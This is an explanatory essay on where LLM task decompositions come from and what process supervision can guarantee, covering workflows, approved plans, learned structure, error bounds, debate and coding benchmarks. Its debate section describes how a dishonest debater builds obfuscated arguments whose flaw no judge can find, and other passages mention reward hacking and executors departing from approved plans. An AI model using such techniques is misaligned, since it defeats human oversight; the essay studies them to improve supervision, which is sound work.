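# Human-authored workflows, approved model plans and learned task structure: what each lets process supervision guarantee, and at what cost

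## Where can a task's breakdown into steps come from?

Systems built on large language models now take on tasks with many steps, such as reviewing a medical literature, translating a large program into another programming language, or investigating a question across dozens of websites. Someone or something has to divide these tasks into steps. A *decomposition*, or *task structure*, consists of the subtasks, their order, and the information that passes from one to the next. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 77 works and resources, defines workflow structure in almost the same way.

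*Outcome supervision* means feedback or checks on the final result only, while *process supervision* means feedback or checks on the steps that led to it. Either can happen in training, where the feedback changes the model, or in use, where a failed check can stop a run or send a step back. Unlike outcome supervision, process supervision requires the task to be broken into steps first.

The contrast between process-based and outcome-based systems owes much to a 2022 post by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They placed machine learning systems on a spectrum between the two. Process-based systems break tasks down in ways people can understand, and their reasoning steps are supervised directly. The post puts the James Webb Space Telescope at this end. Its engineers had no record of similar telescopes to go on,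 but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan. Outcome-based systems come from end-to-end optimisation, which adjusts every part at once to improve the final result. The post's example is MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi. One of its three networks predicts the next state of the game and looks like a model of the world. But training tuned all three networks together for reward, so that network need not represent anything a person would recognise.

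Most systems fall somewhere in between. A question-answering system might use separate models to write search queries, pull out relevant passages and condense them, each trained on human demonstrations. Its designers can keep that division and still let the query-writing model learn whatever queries lead to highly rated final answers.

Ought preferred process supervision for two reasons. Many important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, offer no outcomes to train on, and where outcome measures exist, a system can game them (in training, this is called reward hacking). Ought also conceded in the post that end-to-end training could almost always improve a system that began with a meaningful decomposition, by any single metric, but the system's components would soon stop making sense in isolation.

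In an early experiment, process and outcome supervision differed more in the quality of reasoning than in the accuracy of answers. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared them on grade-school word problems. Models that learned from final-answer correctness got 23.5% of answers wrong, against 22.3% for models that imitated human-written solutions. Among solutions with the right answer, 12.4% contained a wrong step for the best model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) directly against final answers, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. These figures are uncertain. The first could be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8% and the second from 0.5% to 7.1%, depending on whether one rater or both had to flag a mistake. Surprisingly, when a reward model (a second model that scores solutions) was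 trained only on outcome labels, its scores agreed better with human judgements of the steps than with those labels. Training against such a model reduced the share of right-answer solutions containing a wrong step to 5.5%.

### One question, 40 papers

Ought's post left open whether "the system designer" or the system itself, while it works, divides a task into steps. A third possibility is for an overseer to approve the system's plan. To compare these arrangements, suppose a doctor gives a system 40 papers and asks whether a certain drug lowers blood pressure.

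In an *engineered workflow*, people write the decomposition as code or fixed instructions before the system runs. Here the engineers might settle on six steps:

1. State the question precisely: which patients, what dose, compared with what.
2. Screen each paper for relevance and study design.
3. Link papers that report the same trial.
4. Extract the change in blood pressure from each trial.
5. Rate each trial's risk of bias.
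6. Pool the results and write the answer.

A program that answers questions about drugs may use a language model to do the work inside every step, but the program calls the steps in the same order for every drug. Ought sketched a similar procedure for deciding whether to take iron supplements, with a loop that relaxes the question and searches again if no study passes the screening. Ought's *Factored Cognition* calls programs that describe how to break down a task "recipes".

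An *approved plan* is a breakdown that a model proposes for a particular question and an *overseer* accepts, perhaps after edits. The overseer is the person or model that judges plans, steps or results. The doctor might read a five-step proposal, notice that no step links papers from the same trial, and add one. The *executor*, the model or program that carries out a step, begins only after the plan is approved. Google documents a feature like this, called collaborative planning, for its *Gemini Deep Research agent*. The agent returns a research plan, the user can ask for changes over several turns, and the research begins once the user approves.

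*Learned structure* is a decomposition that training or automated search produced because it scored well, and that no person wrote or approved. Given the doctor's question and the papers, the model decides what to read first, whether to link papers and when to stop. It may not use six steps, or any stable number. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes a system that learned to plan and carry out multi-step searches, backtracking where necessary, through end-to-end reinforcement learning on browsing and reasoning tasks. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the reward came from a grading model that compared responses with known answers or rubrics. To find out how such a system divided a task, one has to consult the *trace*, the record of a run's plans, messages, tool calls and written reasoning.

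A plan that a model writes and nobody judges belongs with learned structure too, since only the model's training stands behind it.

### Who wrote it, when it was fixed, what shaped it

Engineers often distinguish workflows from agents, but these labels don't show where a task's breakdown comes from. *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide from Anthropic, defines workflows as systems in which predefined code paths direct the models and tools, and agents as systems in which the model directs its own process. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictability, and agents for tasks where nobody can foresee the number of steps. Yet in one of the guide's five workflow patterns, a model called the *orchestrator* splits up the task and hands the parts to other models. The predefined code does little more than request subtasks, send them out and combine the results, while the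 model decides what the subtasks are.

Two years later, the label "workflow" is even less useful for identifying where a task's steps came from. In 2024 it meant a procedure that engineers had fixed in advance, but Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, now has "dynamic workflows" written by the model. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes them as scripts that run tens to hundreds of subagents in parallel. A separate program executes the script. At the command line, a user may first see the planned phases and can read the script, edit it, run it or cancel. The user can also save the script and reuse it on later tasks, which makes it a fixed procedure that no engineer wrote. According to Anthropic's documentation, the approval prompt never appears in non-interactive runs, and a standing permission rule or an automatic classifier can let the script start.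 A user may therefore approve a script in one run, while the same script starts unread in the next.

Who wrote a task's structure, when it became fixed and what signal shaped it are separate questions. Yue and colleagues classify structures mainly by when they are settled, which can be offline, just before execution or during it. AFlow, one of the systems they survey, runs an automated search over possible workflows, scores each by executing it, and keeps a good one for reuse. No person designs the resulting workflow, but it is as fixed before deployment as one written by an engineer.

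| System | Who wrote the structure | When it became fixed | What shaped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded review of the 40 papers | Engineers | Before any question arrived | Engineers' judgement and tests |
| Gemini Deep Research with collaborative planning | A model, with the user's changes | At approval, before the research | The model's training, then the user's judgement |
| Saved Claude Code script | A model | Before the later runs that reuse it | The model's training, and the user's view of the first run |
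| AFlow | An automated search | Before deployment | Task scores and running cost |
| OpenAI deep research | A model | During the run | Grades on responses |

The survey also distinguishes the reusable template, the structure that a particular run used, and the trace of that run. For example, the iron-supplement procedure contains a loop, but only the trace of a run shows how many times the system repeated it.

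The content of the steps can come from a different source than the way the task is divided into them. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Wu and Lu, 2026) describes Conductor, a system in which an orchestrator learns how to divide the task by being trained on the correctness of final answers, while the models that carry out the subtasks stay frozen.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*. They wrote a format for analysing a chess position, which set out the claims to make about each candidate move and their order, and taught it to models with 10,000 synthetic examples. Reinforcement learning then shaped what the models wrote inside the format. When only the final move earned reward, one model's accuracy rose from 21% to 53%, but the share of positions where it picked the move it had itself rated highest fell from 96% to 72%. This is close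 to the erosion that Ought had predicted, since the human-written structure survived but the steps inside it supported the conclusion less often. Rewarding the intermediate claims as well, after checking them against a chess engine, gave 54% accuracy and 98% consistency. This remedy relies on an engine that can check every claim with little computation, and no such engine exists for judging the risk of bias in a drug trial.

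The source of the structure also doesn't determine whether anyone grades the results. In all three cases, the doctor's hospital could compare the system's answers with published reviews and use the scores for further training. Yue and colleagues give the example of DSPy, a tool that takes a human-written pipeline and searches for prompts that raise a chosen score. The result is still an engineered workflow, though it uses outcome supervision to choose the prompts.

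### Three ways to get a wrong answer

The blood-pressure system can fail because of its decomposition, because of a step, or because execution strayed from the decomposition.

A *structure error* is a decomposition that would give a wrong result even if every step were done correctly. One example is leaving out the step that links reports of the same study. *Collecting data*, a chapter by Li, Higgins and Deeks in the Cochrane handbook for systematic reviews, treats the study rather than the report as the unit of interest, so reviewers have to identify and link multiple reports of one study. Suppose the 40 papers describe only ten trials of equal size, each reported four times, and the pooled estimate is a fall of 2 mmHg with a standard error of 1.5. The 95% interval then runs from a fall of 4.9 to a rise of 0.9, so it is unclear whether the drug works. A system that reads every paper correctly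 but counts 40 separate trials will halve the standard error, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. Its interval will run from a fall of 3.5 to a fall of 0.5, and it will wrongly conclude that the trials show the drug works.

A *step error* is a step done wrongly within a sound decomposition, such as copying a standard deviation from a table as if it were a standard error. A *departure* occurs when the executor does something other than what the decomposition specifies. For example, it might read only 30 papers in full and fill in the rest from abstracts when the instructions require the full text of all 40.

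These categories allow some simple accounting. Let *d* be the probability of a structure error, *e*₁ to *e*ₙ the probabilities that each of the *n* steps goes wrong given what it received, and *h* the probability of a departure. Assume that a sound structure, correct steps and faithful execution together ensure a correct result. Every failure then involves at least one of these errors. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound, so

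P(failure) ≤ *d* + (*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ) + *h*.

With illustrative values of *d* = 0.03, six steps at 0.01 each, and *h* = 0.02, the probability of failure is at most 0.03 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.11.

The bound of 0.11 holds even if the errors are not independent, which matters because one badly written paper can easily cause errors in both screening and extraction. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 0.105. If they tended to occur together, it would be lower.

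The assumption depends on what counts as a "sound" structure. If several of the trials are fraudulent, a system can follow a sensible procedure perfectly and still be wrong, unless a sound structure must include a test for fraud. Step size also matters. An error rate of 0.01 for screening all 40 papers allows only about 0.00025 per paper, if the same sum applies within the step. A long task can make the bound useless, because a hundred steps at 0.01 each bring the total to 1.

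Grading final results estimates the left-hand side of the inequality without separating the terms on the right. Wu and Lu faced a version of this problem when training orchestrators. The same decomposition may succeed when several models work on a subtask together and fail when one works alone, so a single final score cannot show which decision was bad. They held the decomposition fixed, tried different ways of carrying it out, and compared the results. Final grades also miss errors that happen not to affect the result, such as the wrong steps that Uesato and colleagues counted in solutions with correct answers.

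The source of a task's structure affects who can check each term and when. Statisticians can check the hand-coded review for structure errors before any question arrives, and each correction applies to every later question. Because a program calls the steps in order, departures are largely limited to what a model does within a step. When a model proposes a plan instead, the doctor can try to reduce *d* for that one question before the research starts, but *h* now needs monitoring, because approving a plan does not by itself make the executor follow it.

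When the model decides the structure during the run, an inspector has no document to check in advance, only the trace and a tally of right and wrong results afterwards. Unless the model states a plan first, there is also no stated decomposition for execution to depart from. By contrast, a template from an automated search like AFlow's exists before deployment, and an engineer can read it. Under all three sources, a person, a model or a program can check steps for errors, provided something marks where one step ends and the next begins.

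## What does a workflow written by engineers guarantee?

An engineered workflow guarantees whatever its code controls. In the review of 40 blood-pressure papers, the program always screens papers before it extracts any numbers, and no model can skip the step that links duplicate reports. The engineers also decide what input each step receives. They might give the extraction step a trial's results tables but not the abstract, so that the trial's stated conclusion cannot influence which number the model copies. Every step returns its output to the program, so the engineers can add a check after any step. A rule could reject a negative standard error, and the program could wait for a statistician to approve the bias ratings before pooling the results.

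Some of these guarantees are weaker than they seem. If the program contains a loop, as Ought's iron-supplement procedure does, a model's screening decisions determine how many times the loop runs, and the engineers can guarantee only a maximum. If a step has access to web search, the program no longer controls all of that step's input.

The code does not ensure that the division into steps suits the papers at hand. A workflow designed for randomised trials will run to the end on 40 observational studies and return an answer. The code also does not ensure that each step's result is correct. A format check can confirm that the extraction step returned a number in mmHg, but the number may come from the wrong group of patients. A step's name describes only what the engineers asked for. In a step named "rate the risk of bias", a model might base its rating on the prestige of the journal.

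### Does the answer depend on the steps?

Engineers who control what a step sees can at least tell whether its input mattered, as Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) explain in *Iterated Decomposition*. When a model writes its reasoning and then its answer in one response, nobody can verify that the answer depended on the reasoning. But if one call writes the reasoning, and a second call receives it without anything else that would let it solve the task directly, the reasoning must have contributed to the answer.

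Without that separation, the dependence is weak. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested it on tasks where a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into an answer. In one task, a model marked six to eight rubric items for a chemistry answer as true or false, then gave a score that should have been the weighted sum of the items. The experimenters edited the rubric and asked for the score again, with the student's answer still in view. They did the same with fact-checking questions, queries about tables and traces of short programs. They tested twelve open models of up to 235 billion parameters, with any built-in reasoning mode switched off.

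On three of the four tasks, the share of cases in which a model's answer matched its structure fell by about 20 percentage points, on average, when the answer also had to match the edited structure. The largest model's output matched its own program trace 74% of the time, but matched both the original and the edited trace only 16% of the time. Models that can work out the answer directly from the program need the trace less. Models also generally followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that repaired one, which is a worse problem for anyone hoping to supervise by correction.

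Most of the problem disappeared when the model passed its structure to an external tool that computed the answer. The engineers of the drug review could similarly have the model fill in the bias checklist and ordinary code compute the overall rating from it. If a doctor then corrected an item, the code would always use the corrected item, whereas a model that rates the paper with the text still in view may give the same rating regardless of the correction. Using code guarantees only the link from checklist to rating, since the model can still fill in the checklist by a shortcut.

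Asking for steps in a prompt is a poor substitute for building them into a workflow. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a test on 100 sentiment-classification examples in which DeepSeek-V3.2 was told to break down the key indicators one by one. A measure of how much the answer depended on individual steps rose from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. However, *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which splitting a question into subquestions before answering made the steps and the final answer more consistent. Consistency is weaker than dependence, though, and the models that Somov and colleagues tested often gave answers that were consistent with their steps but didn't depend on them.

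### Repairing a decomposition by hand

Even when the steps do shape the answer, someone has to check whether they are the right steps. Ought did this with *iterated decomposition*, which Reppert and colleagues developed while working on its research assistant, Elicit. A developer starts with a minimal workflow, runs it on examples with known answers and scores the results. For each failure, the developer searches the trace for the step that went wrong, then splits that step, rewrites its prompt or gives it more context. The developer repeats this until accuracy is good enough or the budget runs out. Ought built a viewer for these traces, called ICE, which shows the inputs and outputs of every call in a run, even when there are thousands.

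One task was to decide whether a clinical trial had used a placebo. The starting workflow ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance and passed the top one to a 2022 OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, which answered the question. It got 14 of 48 trials wrong, and all 14 had used a placebo. In ten of them, the trace showed that the chosen paragraph contained no evidence of one. In the other four, the paragraph mentioned a placebo without fully describing it, and the model answered that there was none.

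The researchers replaced this with two branches modelled on how they read papers themselves. One identified the groups in the trial and checked whether any looked like a placebo group. The other answered the question for each paragraph and combined the answers. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%.

The traces showed that nearly all of the gain came from the paragraph branch. The other branch looked sensible and ran on every paper, but it contributed almost nothing because whenever it found a likely placebo group, it also found that participants might be able to tell which group they were in, and so returned "unclear". A simple keyword rule that looked for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the same question, but only 10% on describing the placebo.

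| Task in Reppert and colleagues | Test items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial have? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants adhere to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

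The test sets were small. The 65% for describing placebos means 13 papers out of 20, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 43% to 82%. The result in the last row is more encouraging than its sample size suggests, because the researchers had built that workflow for the medical questions and reused it in another field.

Good judgement about which steps to include did not remove the need to measure their effects. On the adherence question, adding a step that reread the selected paragraphs together and removed redundant ones lowered accuracy from 61% to 54%. Perfect paragraph selection would not have been enough either, because the original answering step was still wrong 23% of the time when the researchers gave it the right paragraphs.

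The method also needs correct answers, which the developers always had and used to decide which traces to read. On a task without known outcomes, such as long-range policy forecasting, a developer could still read traces but would have no list of failures to start from.

### Summarising a book that the judge has not read

OpenAI's book summariser addressed a different problem. Good summaries existed in principle, but judging one meant reading the whole book. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes a fixed program that divided each book so that nobody had to read all of it to judge a summary.

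The program cuts the text into passages of about 600 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the same model summarises the result. The program repeats this until one summary remains. An average book yields about 200 passages and 20 summaries at the next level, and there are typically two more levels above that. Since a passage from chapter 20 may make little sense alone, the program also gives the model as many earlier summaries from the same level as will fit.

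Human judges worked on one node at a time, comparing two candidate summaries with the model's input at that node, either a passage or a set of lower summaries. For a passage this took a few minutes, whereas reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train the summariser. Each node's summary was rewarded separately, so the model received no extra reward if a summary proved useful at higher nodes.

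OpenAI paid two people to read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the final summaries on a seven-point scale. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Summaries written by human readers sometimes received the same scores but were much better on average. Producing any plausible summary of a whole novel was still an achievement for a model of that time, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at once.

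Ratings of whole-book summaries were well below the ratings at any individual level of the tree. One reason is that errors in lower-level summaries carry over into the summaries built from them. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he had proposed marriage. A judge one level up sees the summary but not the novel, so they have no reason to object when the next summary repeats the mistake. The checks also got worse higher in the tree. Wu and colleagues found that judges agreed with each other less when the summaries they were working from were less coherent.

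A person can trace a false statement like the proposal down the tree to the passage it came from. Omissions are harder to find because they leave nothing to trace. Wu and colleagues give the example of a growing love or resentment that a novelist conveys through small details in many chapters. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so a good summariser omits them all, and the book's main theme never reaches the top-level summary. This is a structure error, and someone judging any single node would find nothing wrong.

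Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let judges and models consult the original text at every level, but their models' short context ruled it out. The advice about hiding information involves a trade-off, because a step that sees only the previous step's output must depend on that output but cannot detect errors in it.

### When correct steps give a wrong answer

Checking every step is enough if dividing the task preserves all the information the answer needs and the checker can recognise an error from the material available. The book summariser met neither condition, and much simpler tasks can fail the first. Suppose a program has to find the second-smallest number in the list 3, 8, 5, 4, 9, 7. It splits the list in half and asks for the second-smallest number in each part. The correct replies are 5 and 7, but the answer is 4, which can't be recovered by combining them. Asking for the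 two smallest numbers in each half solves the problem.

The example comes, without these numbers, from Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*. They express the score that a divided system retains, as a fraction of the ideal, as a product:

retained score = (what the division preserves) × (quality of merging) × (quality of the work on each part).

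If the division of the task preserves only 70% of the attainable score, the system reaches only 70% even when every part is done and merged perfectly. Better models and better step checks cannot raise that limit.

Splitting a text into chunks can still work better when a single model handles long text badly. Xu and colleagues prove that chunking is better beyond some length if a model's losses grow faster than linearly with the length of the text while the losses per chunk stay bounded. In their experiments, most models' accuracy at looking up a value fell rapidly beyond tens of thousands of tokens. Weaker models reading in chunks often did better than GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reading everything at once. Engineers had fixed the overall pattern of workers and a manager that merges their results, but a planner model chose the chunks and wrote the instructions.

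Fixed divisions also help where code can take over part of the work. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (October 2026) compared nine models, from one with 494 million parameters to a frontier system. It reports that all nine scored identically on the sub-tasks that remained once code handled whatever followed fixed rules. On the one task that did not decompose, scores still depended on the model's strength.

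Decomposing a task does not supply knowledge that a model lacks. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) used decompositions that people had verified by hand. The gaps remained, and bad decompositions could not explain them. Decomposition did make models better at answering "I don't know". The paper also gives a rough idea of how much the human verification mattered. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote the decompositions instead, 17 of the 120 that the researchers inspected were invalid.

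A system can also correct small steps individually. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the smallest possible subtasks, applies error correction to each, and discards any output whose form suggests an error. If each of a million steps has an error rate of one in ten million, the union bound limits their total contribution to the probability of failure to 0.1. Correction can achieve this rate when an error is visible within the step, but it cannot recover a number that was lost when the task was divided into steps.

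People who see one step at a time also miss visible errors. Ought (2020) tested this with claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. Experts who had read a review wrote a claim that was clearly true or clearly false and supported it with smaller claims and quotations. Other experts added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge then saw a single step and estimated whether its conclusion followed. A claim passed only if all its steps passed.

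With the most favourable settings, which Ought chose after seeing the data, 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones passed. The judges disagreed so much that the results depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates. Under another reasonable setting, nine false claims passed. In eight of these, judges missed that part of the claim had no evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting points showed that the reviewer was glad the film had spread, and that the film was political. But the reviewer was actually pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history.

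Other steps were misleading because they left out context. Two quotations describing a film's activists as "rich kids" and "brats" made it seem likely that they were in high school. The review mentioned elsewhere that one was a college graduate, but the evidence against the claim was spread across the text, so no short quotation could correct that impression.

### Obfuscated arguments

Ought's experts were trying to write fair arguments. Arguments written to mislead can be much worse. *Debate update*, a 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano, reports experiments with debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their judges. Two debaters defend different answers, and each round they narrow the debate to one disputed part of the argument, until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. People played the debaters and argued about physics problems. A dishonest debater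 could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano called these *obfuscated arguments*.

One illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but nobody has published them. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that the number is prime could divide the possible factors up to its square root into thousands of intervals and claim that each interval contains no factor. All but one of these claims are true. The honest debater knows that one is false but can't say which without finding the factor. Whichever interval the judge picks will almost certainly contain no factor.

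In that case the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is known to be hard and testing for primes is not. The honest debater had no similar reply to the physics arguments. To construct a misleading argument of this kind, a debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues for it, and repeats the process. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove anything. Honest arguments looked much the same. Two of them had reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side.

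Spot checks don't help much either. If an argument has 10,000 steps and a single flaw, a judge who checks 100 of them at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Spot checks work much better if the conclusion can survive some mistakes. If it could be false only when at least 500 steps were wrong, 100 random checks of an argument for a false conclusion would miss every flaw less than 0.6% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that such a procedure can be trusted only with arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive some errors, and they doubted that many important decisions have arguments of either kind. They thought the problem might also limit iterated amplification, which trains models on large tasks by breaking them into smaller ones.

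One reply is to require debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check, instead of zooming in. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, this can be infeasible even for an AI system, because a computation that is short in the system's own terms may become enormously long when translated into human terms.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the practice of zooming in on one subclaim at a time but changes the rules. A prover divides a claim into subclaims, and an estimator only has to give the probability of each. The prover then selects one subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim further. A person judges the last round. The prover earns a reward only if it gets the direction of the error right, and the reward is proportional to the size of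 the error.

Under these rules, hiding a flaw gains the prover very little. Suppose there are ten subclaims, one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover has to choose one and most likely picks a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an estimator can avoid losing to a dishonest prover with comparable computation.

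Some honest arguments lose too, because an honest prover can be sure of winning only with a *stable* argument. Suppose each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are correlated. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε. The paper's example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. For a chain of *q* steps that must all be right, ρ is *q*, because the errors could fall on a different step each time. The protocol takes less work than checking the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims, which rules out a chain like this. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main proof that came from an earlier definition of stability.

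Engineers who write the workflow remove the most direct opportunity for obfuscation, because a dishonest debater needs to choose the subclaims. The opportunity returns wherever a step requires a model to write an argument, such as a justification of a bias rating. Stability also matters for honest mistakes. Pooling many trials is fairly stable, but the six steps of the drug review form a chain, so one bad linking step can spoil the result. Engineers can add a second route to the same conclusion, but they then have to check that both routes contribute. Reppert and colleagues added a second route to their placebo workflow, and only one of the two contributed.

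## Do engineered workflows still pay as models improve?

A fixed sequence of steps stops a model from skipping a check, but it also rules out any route that the engineers did not plan. The better a model is at choosing its own steps, the more it could lose from this restriction. Software repair has the clearest record of how this effect has changed, because researchers have tried both fixed and model-chosen steps on the same benchmark, SWE-bench, since 2024. For each task in the benchmark, a system receives a real GitHub issue and the code it concerns, and has to write a change to the code, called a patch, that passes the benchmark's tests.

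### From Agentless to a bare loop

In 2024 most code repair systems were agents that searched files, edited code and ran commands in whatever order the model chose. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) argued that models weren't yet good at choosing their own steps. A run could take 30 or 40 turns, an early mistake could affect every later turn, and developers struggled to find where a run went wrong. The paper proposed a program that always located the fault, wrote patches and tested them, in that order.

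To locate the fault, the program shows the model the names of the files, adds a text-similarity search, and keeps three files. The model then sees an outline of the classes and functions in those files, picks some, reads their code, and chooses where to edit. The program repeats this last choice four times and requests ten patches for each set of locations. It also requests 40 tests meant to reproduce the bug, discards any that don't reproduce it on the original code, and keeps the most common one. Finally, it selects the most common patch among those that break the fewest existing tests and pass the new one.

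With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite (32%), at an average cost of $0.70 per problem. SWE-agent solved 18% with the same model at $2.53 per problem. Agentless beat every open-source agent, though the best commercial system reached 43%. When its final step used only voting, Agentless solved 77 problems. Adding the two kinds of test raised that to 96.

Researchers also used later versions of the workflow to train models. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Agentless-style steps. It solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems, and no other workflow had scored higher. After further training on 5,000 records of agents at work, the model solved 48.6% of the problems in a single attempt when run as an agent. Yang and colleagues argue that skills learned in the workflow, such as locating a fault, carry over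 to agents. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also uses a simplified Agentless for reinforcement learning on patch writing.

As models improved, much simpler agents beat these scores. In mini-SWE-agent, the model's only tool is a command line. It issues a command, reads the output and decides what to do next. The maintainers of SWE-bench use this loop to compare models on equal terms. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, last updated in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 solves 97.0% of problems in this loop at $1.29 each, and GPT-5.6 Luna solves 93.0% at $0.04. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores are too close to the maximum.

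| System | Who chooses the next step | Model | Solved on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Model | GPT-4o | 23.2% |
| Agentless | Program | GPT-4o | 38.8% |
| Kimi-Dev as a workflow | Program | Kimi-Dev | 60.4% |
| Kimi-Dev as an agent | Model | Kimi-Dev, trained further | 48.6% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Model | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Model | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% |

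Better models account for much of this rise. Vals AI lists no Agentless runs with the new models, so the table can't show how far a fixed workflow would now lag behind. On these scores, a workflow could add at most three more points.

The software around a model, or *harness*, also seems to matter less than it did. The 2026 survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* found that GPT-4o scored from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness, with Agentless the highest. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%. More elaborate harnesses can still save money. According to Vals AI, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% of tasks in the bare loop and 85.8% in Claude Code, but Claude Code cost about a third as much.

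### Same model, same time limit

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) separated the effect of structure from that of the model. Its tasks came from MLE-bench, where a system builds machine learning models and competes against scores people have already posted. In the main comparisons, every system had the same model, the same hardware and 24 hours.

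By far the largest gain came from letting the model read files and run code itself. After that, no added structure gave a significant improvement. Four rules for searching through candidate solutions differed by at most 2.7 percentile points, which could be chance. On 14 tasks, a single long session in which the model decided what to try won a medal 55.7% of the time. The rate fell to 45.2% when the model was encouraged to delegate to subagents, and to 33.3% with three copies that could message each other.

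The single session also matched or beat four published harnesses with every frontier model tested. With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, one of the four did slightly better, though the margin was uncertain. This fits the pattern in software repair, where a fixed structure helped weaker models most.

Other evidence suggests that harnesses still matter, but little of it bears on fixed steps. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test of 50 mobile programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved one task (2%) in one harness and six (12%) in another. Both harnesses let the model choose the order of steps. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) argues that a good harness helps strong models on complex tasks, but it defines a harness as everything that keeps an agent running over many turns. More engineering doesn't reliably help, either. *Don't Blame the Large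 Language Model* (2026) tested 35 releases of coding harnesses with the model held constant, and Brilliantov and colleagues report that it found no significant improvement.

### Do more agents help?

Engineers can also impose a fixed structure by giving several agents set roles and rules for talking to each other. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six such arrangements with a single agent on 3,302 problems from ten benchmarks, with three runs of each arrangement. All used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model.

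| Arrangement | Accuracy | Tokens used, relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 1.00 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 |

Only EvoAgent, which searches automatically for better agent prompts, beat the single agent overall. The five arrangements with fixed roles all did worse, although each was better at something. LLM-Debate gained almost ten points on one of two programming benchmarks. ChatEval, in which agents discuss an answer, scored 85.3% on following detailed instructions, against 63.1% for the single agent. But it solved only 4.4% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while the single agent solved 48.9%.

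Discussion among agents sometimes turned correct answers into wrong ones. In one ChatEval run on school mathematics, Fu and colleagues could read the first agent's answer on 371 problems. By the end of the discussion, 36 of those answers had changed from right to wrong and only six from wrong to right.

The benefit also depended on the model. On GAIA, a set of research tasks that need web searches and files, Jarvis solved 46.7% of the tasks with GPT-4.1, while the single agent solved 37.6%. With Qwen3-32B, all six arrangements did worse than the single agent. Fu and colleagues ran each GAIA comparison only once.

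The choice of structure matters too. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (Cadet, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 28,568 workflows that an automated search had produced for logic and number puzzles. Workflows in which agents added to a shared document scored 0.135 higher on a 0-to-1 scale than those in which agents debated.

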